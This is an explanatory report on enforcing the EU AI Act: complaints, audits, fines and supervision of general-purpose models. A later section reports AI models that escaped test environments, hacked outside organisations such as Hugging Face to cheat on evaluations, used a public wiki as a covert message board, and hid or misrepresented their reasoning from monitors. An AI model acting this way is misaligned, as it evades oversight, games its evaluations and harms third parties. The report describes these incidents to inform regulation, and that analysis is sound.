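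The city would then have to justify the gap. Hiring qualified staff is a legitimate aim, and equal error rates would help the city's case. But the city would also have to show that the vendor's criteria reflect what the job requires. If an applicant with a career break can do the work equally well, uninterrupted experience is not necessary, and the defence fails even if the tool measures that experience accurately.

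The city cannot simply lower the pass mark for women, since this would treat individual men worse because of their sex. EU law permits some measures to help an under-represented sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. Correcting the definition of "qualified" is therefore safer than adjusting the scores afterwards.

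Poor records can also hurt an employer, because once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court placed the burden of proof on an employer whose pay system was so opaque that staff could not tell how it worked. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. A city whose logs contain only "ranking completed" would struggle to prove that it did not discriminate.

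### Who should make these choices

Critics of the EU's approach object that it leaves political questions to CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations. Companies can usually afford to send more experts to their committees than charities or trade unions can. Nobody elected these experts, yet a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed compliant. A standard that favoured equal error rates could settle the question for thousands of employers, even though parliaments have never debated it.

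The standards may do less than this objection assumes. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine the Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" and identify four choices behind any accuracy claim: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what result is good enough. Their example is an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well.

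Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to cover how to select, test and document measures, but not which errors matter most. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and the uses of AI differ too much for one threshold. Providers would then make these choices, subject to later review by authorities. The same is likely true of fairness. If so, providers rather than standards bodies will have too much power over fairness, because they choose first and may never explain their choices to the people affected.

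Courts can still find that a tool discriminates even if it complies with an AI standard, because that compliance creates no presumption of compliance with discrimination law. The Court of Justice has also held since 2016 that it can interpret harmonised standards. Court review is an important safeguard, but the tool may have ranked applicants for years before someone brings a case.

The Act also created an Advisory Forum, which brings together companies, civil society and academics to advise the Commission and the AI Board. FRA, CEN and CENELEC are permanent members. The Commission must consult the Forum when it requests standards or prepares common specifications, but it made its main request for standards in 2023, before the Forum existed. At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views, as Uuk reports.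 They also adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and agents as possible topics. The Forum lets civil society present its views, but it can only advise and started too late to shape much of the first set of standards.

The people affected could also take part directly. A recital to the Act suggests involving stakeholders in fundamental rights impact assessments, and *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory procedure for deployers. Article 27 does not require this, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that consulting affected groups and independent experts is only recommended. It adds that the Parliament's 2023 version would have required the assessment to cover more, including the specific risks to marginalised people and detailed plans to reduce harm.

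The city could easily consult a trade union, a group for older jobseekers, and parents returning to work. It could show them the table of results and ask which errors worry them most. They might spot the problem with career breaks before it harmed any applicant. But they may also disagree with each other, because a measure that helps one group can prevent members of another from getting an interview.

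The city's elected council can then make the decision in public. Its vote would have a democratic authority that the vendor and a standards committee lack, though it would not make an unlawful tool lawful. The council has to vote before the purchase, while the city can still write the definition of "qualified" and the fairness measure into the contract.

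## Investigating a system already in use

Suppose the vendor launches the CV tool in January 2028 and the city starts using it immediately, so the high-risk rules apply from the start. In April the city rejects the applicant aged 56, and the national authority has to decide whether to examine the tool. As the law firm Sorainen (2026) notes, enforcement of the prohibitions and the transparency duties began in August 2026, so authorities can already investigate a chatbot presented as a person.

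### How a case begins

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be a victim, so a trade union or a rival vendor can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not require it to open a case, reach a decision or answer by a certain date. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell a complainant about progress or the outcome within three months, and she can go to court if it does not. The rejected applicant would therefore be wise to complain to both authorities. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report infringements, and one of the vendor's developers may know far more about the ranking than any applicant does.

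The vendor itself must report serious incidents. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, these include:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

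The vendor must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several countries. The vendor may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows. Like the rules on the EU database, these Article 73 duties most likely start to apply with the high-risk rules.

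Age discrimination by the CV tool could count as a serious incident. But a company will rarely conclude on its own that its product discriminates, and one that never compares results across age groups may never become "aware" of an incident. Incident reporting will probably work better for deaths and power cuts than for discrimination.

After reporting, the vendor must investigate. It must tell the authority before altering the tool in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters with software because an overnight update can remove both the fault and the evidence of it.

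Article 72 should make it harder for a vendor to stay ignorant. It requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from customers. The CV vendor might ask each employer every three months for interview rates by age group. The authority would have a much stronger case if it found that the vendor had ignored these figures than if it had to discover the bias itself. The Commission was due to prescribe a binding template for the plan. Under the 2026 amendments, it is instead due to issue guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to recruitment tools.

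An authority can also open an investigation without a report or complaint. It might search the EU database for recruitment software whose providers claim the exemption in Article 6(3), or join other countries' authorities in examining a category of high-risk system that poses a serious risk in at least two countries. Job applicants rarely know enough to complain, so in recruitment these checks may find more problems than complaints do.

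### Documents, tests and source code

Starting with documents takes the least effort. Article 74(12) gives the authority full access to the vendor's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its work requires. The vendor may have to provide this access remotely.

The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, adds powers that authorities already use for toys and electrical goods. They can inspect premises without notice, obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act allows them to inspect and take samples remotely. An inspector could therefore pose as a small employer, subscribe to the CV tool and test the version ordinary customers get.

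Suppose she submits 200 pairs of CVs. The two CVs in each pair show equivalent qualifications and experience, but one suggests an applicant aged 30 and the other an applicant aged 56. The older applicant scores lower in 130 pairs, higher in 50 and the same in 20. If age made no difference, the 180 pairs with different scores would split roughly 90 to 90, and chance would seldom move either number by more than about 13. The split of 130 to 50 is far outside this range.

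She has to build the pairs carefully. If the older applicant graduated in 1994 but lists only the last ten years of work, the tool may be reacting to the apparent gap rather than to age. The size of the score difference also matters, since a single point out of 100 may not keep anyone from getting an interview.

The authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks that the vendor's data and documents allow, or found them insufficient. A clear test result can therefore weaken the request, because the vendor can argue that the tests already answered the authority's question. The authority would have a better argument if it suspected that the tool recognised test accounts and treated them differently.

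An authority may also learn little from the code of a tool built on a language model, because the tool's behaviour depends largely on the model's parameters. Annex VII expressly lets notified bodies examine those parameters in some circumstances, but Article 74 does not mention them, so a vendor could dispute whether an authority may demand them. An authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

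Authorities must protect trade secrets, request only data they strictly need, and delete the data afterwards. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of a sensitive system, the technical file stays on that authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. This protects operations, but it also means fewer people can check the systems that can do the most harm to individuals.

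### From a finding to an order

Which procedure follows depends on what the authority suspects.

| | Article 79 | Article 80 | Article 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | The provider wrongly used the exemption in Article 6(3) | A high-risk system follows the Act but still presents a risk |
| Example | The CV tool marks down older applicants | A "preparatory" tool also recommends candidates | Most local employers use one lawful tool, which keeps rejecting the same people |
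| Possible order | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Meet the high-risk requirements | Remove the risk |
| Fine | Possible | For deliberate evasion or a missed deadline | No infringement to fine |

Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must also inform and cooperate with organisations such as the equality body. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Disabling the software counts as a recall, even if nothing is returned.

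| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Authority takes measures after a serious incident report | 7 days |
| Company can respond before an order | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent |
| Company carries out an order under Article 79 | At most 15 working days |
| Other countries or the Commission object to a national ban | 3 months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice |
| Commission decides a disputed case | 6 months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice |

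The evaluation has no time limit, although it will probably be the longest step. But 15 working days is very short for a company that has to find the cause of a bias, retrain a model and test the result. The CV vendor would more likely switch off the ranking and repair it later, which protects applicants but leaves the city to read all the CVs in the meantime.

If the vendor does too little, the authority must take provisional measures, such as a national ban, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions in their own markets. One well-staffed authority can therefore protect applicants throughout the EU. But silence counts as agreement even though an authority with three employees may not have read the file.

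If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the ban contrary to EU law, the Commission consults both sides and decides. It has six months from the original notification, not from the objection, so the two periods in the table overlap. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise the first country must lift the ban, by which time the vendor may have lost half a year of sales there.

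Under Article 80, a provider that misclassified its system because it misread the exemption gets a period to comply and faces a fine under the article only if it misses the deadline. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements is liable to a fine straight away. Intent is hard to prove, but an internal email that recommends calling the product "preparatory" to save the cost of compliance would help show it.

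The article covers only providers that relied on the exemption. If a provider claimed that its system fell outside Annex III altogether, the authority would have to show a risk under Article 79 or use its general powers.

Article 82 covers AI systems that meet the Act's requirements but still pose a risk. The authority must consult the body responsible for the rights at stake before ordering a measure, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified. In the example of employers who all use the same tool, the authority would struggle to design an order, because the vendor cannot choose which employers buy its product. The authority might require the vendor to let each employer set its own criteria, but many employers would probably keep the default.

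### The AI Office's choices

If the vendor or a sister company had made the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office would investigate the vendor. The European Parliament and Council gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and added Articles 75a to 75d on how it may use them. The Office can request information first, but it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation.

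| Option | What the Office gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | Quick cooperation, with no binding decision to challenge | The company can decline to answer |
| Binding decision | A duty to answer, backed by daily penalties | A challenge in the Court of Justice |
| Inspection | Files and explanations that a written reply might omit | Heavy preparation, and little of value in the company's EU offices |
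| Binding commitments | A remedy without having to prove an infringement | No finding of infringement and no fine for past conduct |
| Decision of non-compliance | A finding, orders and possibly a fine | A long case and an appeal |

A company that voluntarily answers a simple request must not give incorrect or misleading information. The Office will often start with a simple request, because a company that wants to settle a misunderstanding has good reason to reply. If the Office suspects that the company will stall or leave things out, a binding decision is the better choice.

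Inspectors may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. They must tell the national authority beforehand, but need not explain the purpose to the company until they carry out the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

Some countries require a judge's permission for such a visit. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask how serious the suspected breach is and why the Office suspects it. The judge cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary or demand information from the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

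The power of entry applies only inside the EU. If the vendor's developers and records are in California, a search of its sales office in Dublin may produce little useful evidence. The Office would then do better to inspect remotely and order the vendor to give access to the system, explain it, and keep relevant data. The order to keep data should come early, since the vendor may otherwise delete its logs after six months.

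A company under investigation can offer commitments. The CV vendor might promise to remove graduation years from its model's input data and to publish results by age group every year. The Office can make the promise binding and close the case, but can reopen it if the vendor breaks the promise, if important facts change, or if the vendor supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Commitments could help applicants years sooner than a contested decision would. The applicant aged 56 gains less, because she gets no finding that the tool broke the law and would have to prove her discrimination claim by other means. Commitments are therefore better suited to problems that the vendor can fix and outsiders can verify than to deliberate concealment.

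If the vendor does not make an acceptable offer, the Office must send it the preliminary findings and the measures under consideration before it can decide that the vendor has not complied. The vendor can see the Office's file on terms the two sides negotiate, and the Office sets the terms if they disagree. The vendor cannot see confidential information, internal papers or correspondence with national authorities, but the Office may still use and disclose what it needs to prove the infringement.

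The Office must publish its decisions on commitments, non-compliance and fines, and name the parties. Other vendors can then learn what the Office expects. Publication may also harm a company that sells to public bodies more than the fine does.

The Office has five years to act from the day a continuing infringement ends. If the vendor sold an unlawful tool from January 2028 to June 2030, the Office would have until June 2035, unless something interrupted the period. Once a decision is final, the Office has five more years to enforce it. These limits allow time for difficult cases, but applicants may wait a long time for an answer. The limits apply only to the AI Office, and national authorities follow their own country's rules.

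### Calculating the maximum fine

Article 99 sets three ceilings on fines, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

| Infringement | Fixed amount | Percentage | Firm with €2 billion turnover | SME with €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% | €140 million | €1.4 million |
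| Most other listed duties | €15 million | 3% | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €20 million | €200,000 |

Without the "higher of" rule, the large firm would risk at most €35 million for a prohibited practice, or 1.75% of its annual turnover, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. The "lower of" rule protects the small firm from a €35 million fine, which would be 175% of its turnover and would almost certainly bankrupt it. For the first two ceilings, the fixed amount and the percentage are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

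The number of employees can affect the maximum fine more than turnover does. An SME has fewer than 250 staff. The 2026 amendments extended the "lower of" rule to small mid-caps, the next size up, but only for the second and third ceilings. The firm with €20 million turnover would therefore face a maximum fine of €1.4 million for a prohibited practice if it had 240 employees, but €35 million if it had 300. The turnover and staff of linked companies also count, so a tiny subsidiary of a large group is not an SME.

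These are maximum fines. When setting the actual amount, the authority must consider all the circumstances, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional, and what the company did to reduce the harm. A vendor that found the age bias, reported it and contacted its customers should pay much less than one that hid its test results. The authority must also take into account earlier fines for the same conduct under the GDPR or another law, so that the total stays proportionate.

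The AI Office can add daily penalties to make a company comply. The rule is clumsily drafted, but the sensible reading is that these penalties are capped at 5% of average daily turnover. For the firm with €2 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day, or €8.2 million for 30 days of refusing to hand over documents. If the Office finds a breach, it can also recover the full cost of its investigation. On appeal, the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

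The city may not face a fine. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, and some, including Germany, largely exempt them from GDPR fines. If the city is exempt, the authority would have to rely on orders and publicity, even if the vendor's product was sound and the city's use of it caused all the harm. The EDPS can, however, fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches.

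### Cases up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no national authority is known to have fined anyone or opened a formal investigation under the AI Act. Some preparatory work is under way. Uuk reports that member states shared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November. The best-known inquiry is at EU level and concerns makers of general-purpose models. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers contest the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*.

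The absence of fines is weak evidence that companies comply. National enforcement had been possible for only four months, most countries had been late to designate an authority, and the strictest duties did not yet apply. Investigations under the GDPR give a better idea of how long a case can take and where it can fail.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold a search engine that identifies people by their faces. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, received the first complaints in May 2020. It examined the service and in November 2021 gave the company two months to stop collecting the data of people in France without a legal basis and to meet their requests for deletion. Clearview did not respond. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million, repeated the order and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In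 spring 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million, for 52 days of delay, because it had received no proof of compliance.

The Italian authority, the Garante, acted faster against Replika, a chatbot that its users treat as a friend or partner. In February 2023 it issued an emergency order telling Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. It reached its final decision more than two years later, in April 2025, and fined Luka €5 million for failings that included having no proper legal basis for processing data and no effective age checks. Under the AI Act, authorities can also act quickly in urgent cases by skipping the hearing that normally comes before an order.

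Clearview's business could now also breach the AI Act's ban on scraping faces to build recognition databases, which carries higher fines. Higher fines would not have solved the CNIL's problem, because Clearview had no office in the EU and did not want to cooperate. Foreign providers of high-risk systems will have to appoint a representative in the EU, who must give authorities documents on request, but a company willing to ignore a €20 million fine may not appoint one. The authority's best option may then be to act against the company's customers, because an employer or a stadium in the authority's own country cannot ignore an order so easily.

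## Examining general-purpose AI models

An inspector can test the CV tool by sending it pairs of CVs, because the tool has one stated purpose. The language model inside it may also write software, answer medical questions and run agents that act on the internet, and its developer cannot list every product that other companies will build on it. An examiner therefore has to find out what the model can do, including when someone tries to use it for harm, and how well the developer controls those capabilities.

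Capabilities are hard to measure because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor tools. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a service with a million sessions a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 cases a day. Testing can also do damage, and two of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models.

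The AI Office's powers over models are separate from its powers over AI systems. The powers over models have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after model providers' duties began to apply.

### The duties of every model provider

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
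- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document their models and give information to other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk. As a customer, the CV vendor benefits from the duty to give information. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it would normally become a model provider only if it used more than a third of the original training's computing power to modify the licensed model.

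The training summary follows an official template. It must list the main data collections and explain the other sources, which should help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). By late August 2026, many developers had published only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

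Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, as EUbusiness notes. An examiner therefore has to check when a model was released before treating a missing document as an infringement.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because these models could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the class, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception despite being above it.

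Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and sabotage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of systemic risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material.

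The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. X, whose chatbot is Grok, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way.

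A signatory to the safety chapter first writes down how much of each risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model, decides whether the risks are within those limits, and sends the AI Office a report justifying the decision. Evaluators should try to bring out everything the model can do, if necessary by testing a version with fewer safeguards, because a criminal might remove the safeguards too.

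The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that already meets the code's conditions, or if it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exception needs close checking because the provider supplies most of the evidence for the comparison.

For incidents, the code turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

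| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies itself out of the company | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code sets these deadlines, so if a company that had not signed it took three weeks to report an incident, the Office would have to rely on the general wording of Article 55.

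### From a request to a withdrawal

| Step | What the AI Office can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss risks and safeguards informally | Since August 2025 |
| Article 91 | Request documents and other information | Since 24 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | None |
| Article 93 | Require changes, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled | None |
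| Article 101 | Fine the provider | None |

The European Commission describes technical dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue makes sense when a provider has misunderstood a duty, but is less effective when the provider knows something it would rather not disclose.

A request under Article 91 must explain its purpose and set a deadline. Companies must answer, and if one does not, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv. The Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

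Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it already has is insufficient. It must consult the AI Board first. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. National authorities face stricter conditions, since they must exhaust other methods before they can see the source code of a high-risk system.

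Under Article 93, the Office can require measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, but the Commission would find it hard to defend a withdrawal as proportionate if it had never tested the model. Providers can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

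Withdrawing a model works best when it runs on its provider's own servers, because the provider can then cut off access in the EU. If the provider has published the model's parameters, anyone may have a copy, and a recall order cannot bring those copies back. Most of the useful examination of open models therefore has to take place before release.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The same ceiling applies to refusing access to a model, so a provider can't lower its maximum fine by blocking a test that might reveal an infringement.

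### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk without being treated as a systemic-risk model. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but does not have to.

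The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf. Otherwise, the experts would have to base their alerts largely on published research and whatever the Office chose to share. Uuk reports that the panel first met in the summer of 2026 and that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. As of early December, the panel was not known to have issued an alert.

The AI Office also runs three channels for outsiders, and the European Commission promises to keep the reports confidential:

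| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build systems on a model | The model's provider |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers | Providers of systems or models |

The complaint tool covers AI systems but not models, so a rejected applicant who suspects that the language model caused the CV tool's age bias has no dedicated channel for complaining about the model. The CV tool's vendor has one but may hesitate to use it, because its product depends on the model's developer. The developer's employees are probably the most valuable source of information, because they may know about failed tests that don't appear in any report.

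### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. It sent a separate request about security to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission did not send it to all such developers because it was already in close contact with some.

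The security questions covered protection against theft of the model by people or other AI systems. They also covered outside evaluators' access, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* summarizes them in English). These are sensible subjects for a first request, because written policies can look alike even though evaluators' actual access varies a great deal.

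### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

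On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed another case, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when. The filing date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September, after researchers described an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on the software repository RubyGems, Regnier said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

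In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them on 9 October, and Virkkunen discussed them at a summit in Dublin soon afterwards. The Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security.

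It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If a newer model does more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, or writes reasoning that does not match what it does, a reviewer may see nothing wrong until the model has acted. That would weaken the developer's safeguards and any later investigation, because the logs would show the attack but not what led to it.

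The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers the two July incidents, a question on which lawyers disagree. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so the companies can argue that it does not apply, however serious the damage.

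The Commission could reply that Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's "development". People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Much depends on whether each model was released. If it was already on sale, or the company released it later, the incident is evidence of how well the company assessed a product that the Act clearly covers. The research exemption would then be a poor defence, because it protects the testing but does not excuse the provider from dealing with what the testing revealed. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which helps the Commission. The Commission would find it much harder to act against a model that is never released, even though such a model may be more dangerous than any on the market.

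### The AI Office's staff

In late July 2026, Stan gave the size of the evaluation unit as 36 people. Two days later, Soares reported a Commission official's figures of 38 staff in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole Office. The 36 and the 38 probably refer to the same team, so the difference is weak evidence that the team grew.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, but the new staff will also have to cover the AI systems that the Office began to supervise in 2026. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

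The Office can get outside help. It has put out a tender for technical assistance, which the European Commission says includes a lot on testing agents, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers of the most capable models. This is good advice, although it leaves dozens of smaller providers with little supervision of their copyright duties.

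### Relying on what providers report

In November 2026, Uuk described an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. A provider calculates its training compute, chooses and runs most of the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, particularly about compute use and evaluation results, and to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary.

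Economic theory supports their concern. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how open to be to auditors and how much to do to prevent harm. Customers can monitor the product, but switching to another is costly, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if it has evidence. The vendor then does exactly as much as the rules demand on openness and no more. Its effort to prevent harm, *e*, is:

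*e* = (*P* / *k*) × (*H* + *A*)

Here *P* is the size of the penalty, *k* measures how quickly the cost of prevention rises, *H* is the vendor's exposure through its own documents and its customers' monitoring, and *A* is its exposure through independent audits. The vendor's effort stops rising once it fully prevents the harm. When customers are locked in, they monitor less, so *H* falls and the vendor does less to prevent harm, even though its paperwork stays in order.

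In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, it falls only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. Their equations imply that in this example an audit exposure of about 0.42, less than half the level they assume, would be enough to eliminate harm however locked in customers are. No real audit would eliminate harm, but the result is a reason to value the Office's power to test models itself, since the provider does not control that evidence.

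Checking compute is feasible with the right records. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Its invoices show that it used 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its logs show that they ran at 40% of capacity. The total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

The model is therefore above the threshold. Making sure the records are complete is the hard part, because a provider could have done some of the training in another data centre.

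The Office could check a provider's test results by repeating a random sample of the tests. If a provider reports 200 results and has misstated 10 of them, an evaluator who repeats 30 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the misstated results. A small team could do this, but repeating reported tests would not reveal any that the provider ran and left out of the report. To find those, the Office would need the provider's internal logs or a whistleblower.

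Replacing providers' own testing altogether would have drawbacks. Providers know their models best and can test them during training, while an outside team starts later and has less computing power. Wider access to a model also creates more opportunities to steal it. A sensible division would leave most testing to providers and have the Office repeat the tests that matter most to the decision to release a model.

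The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Its general position is that it starts with dialogue and can demand access if that fails. It is also trying to make outside evaluators more reliable. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the AI Office reports on a workshop about a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence. Evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop and broadly welcomed the proposal, but had some concerns.

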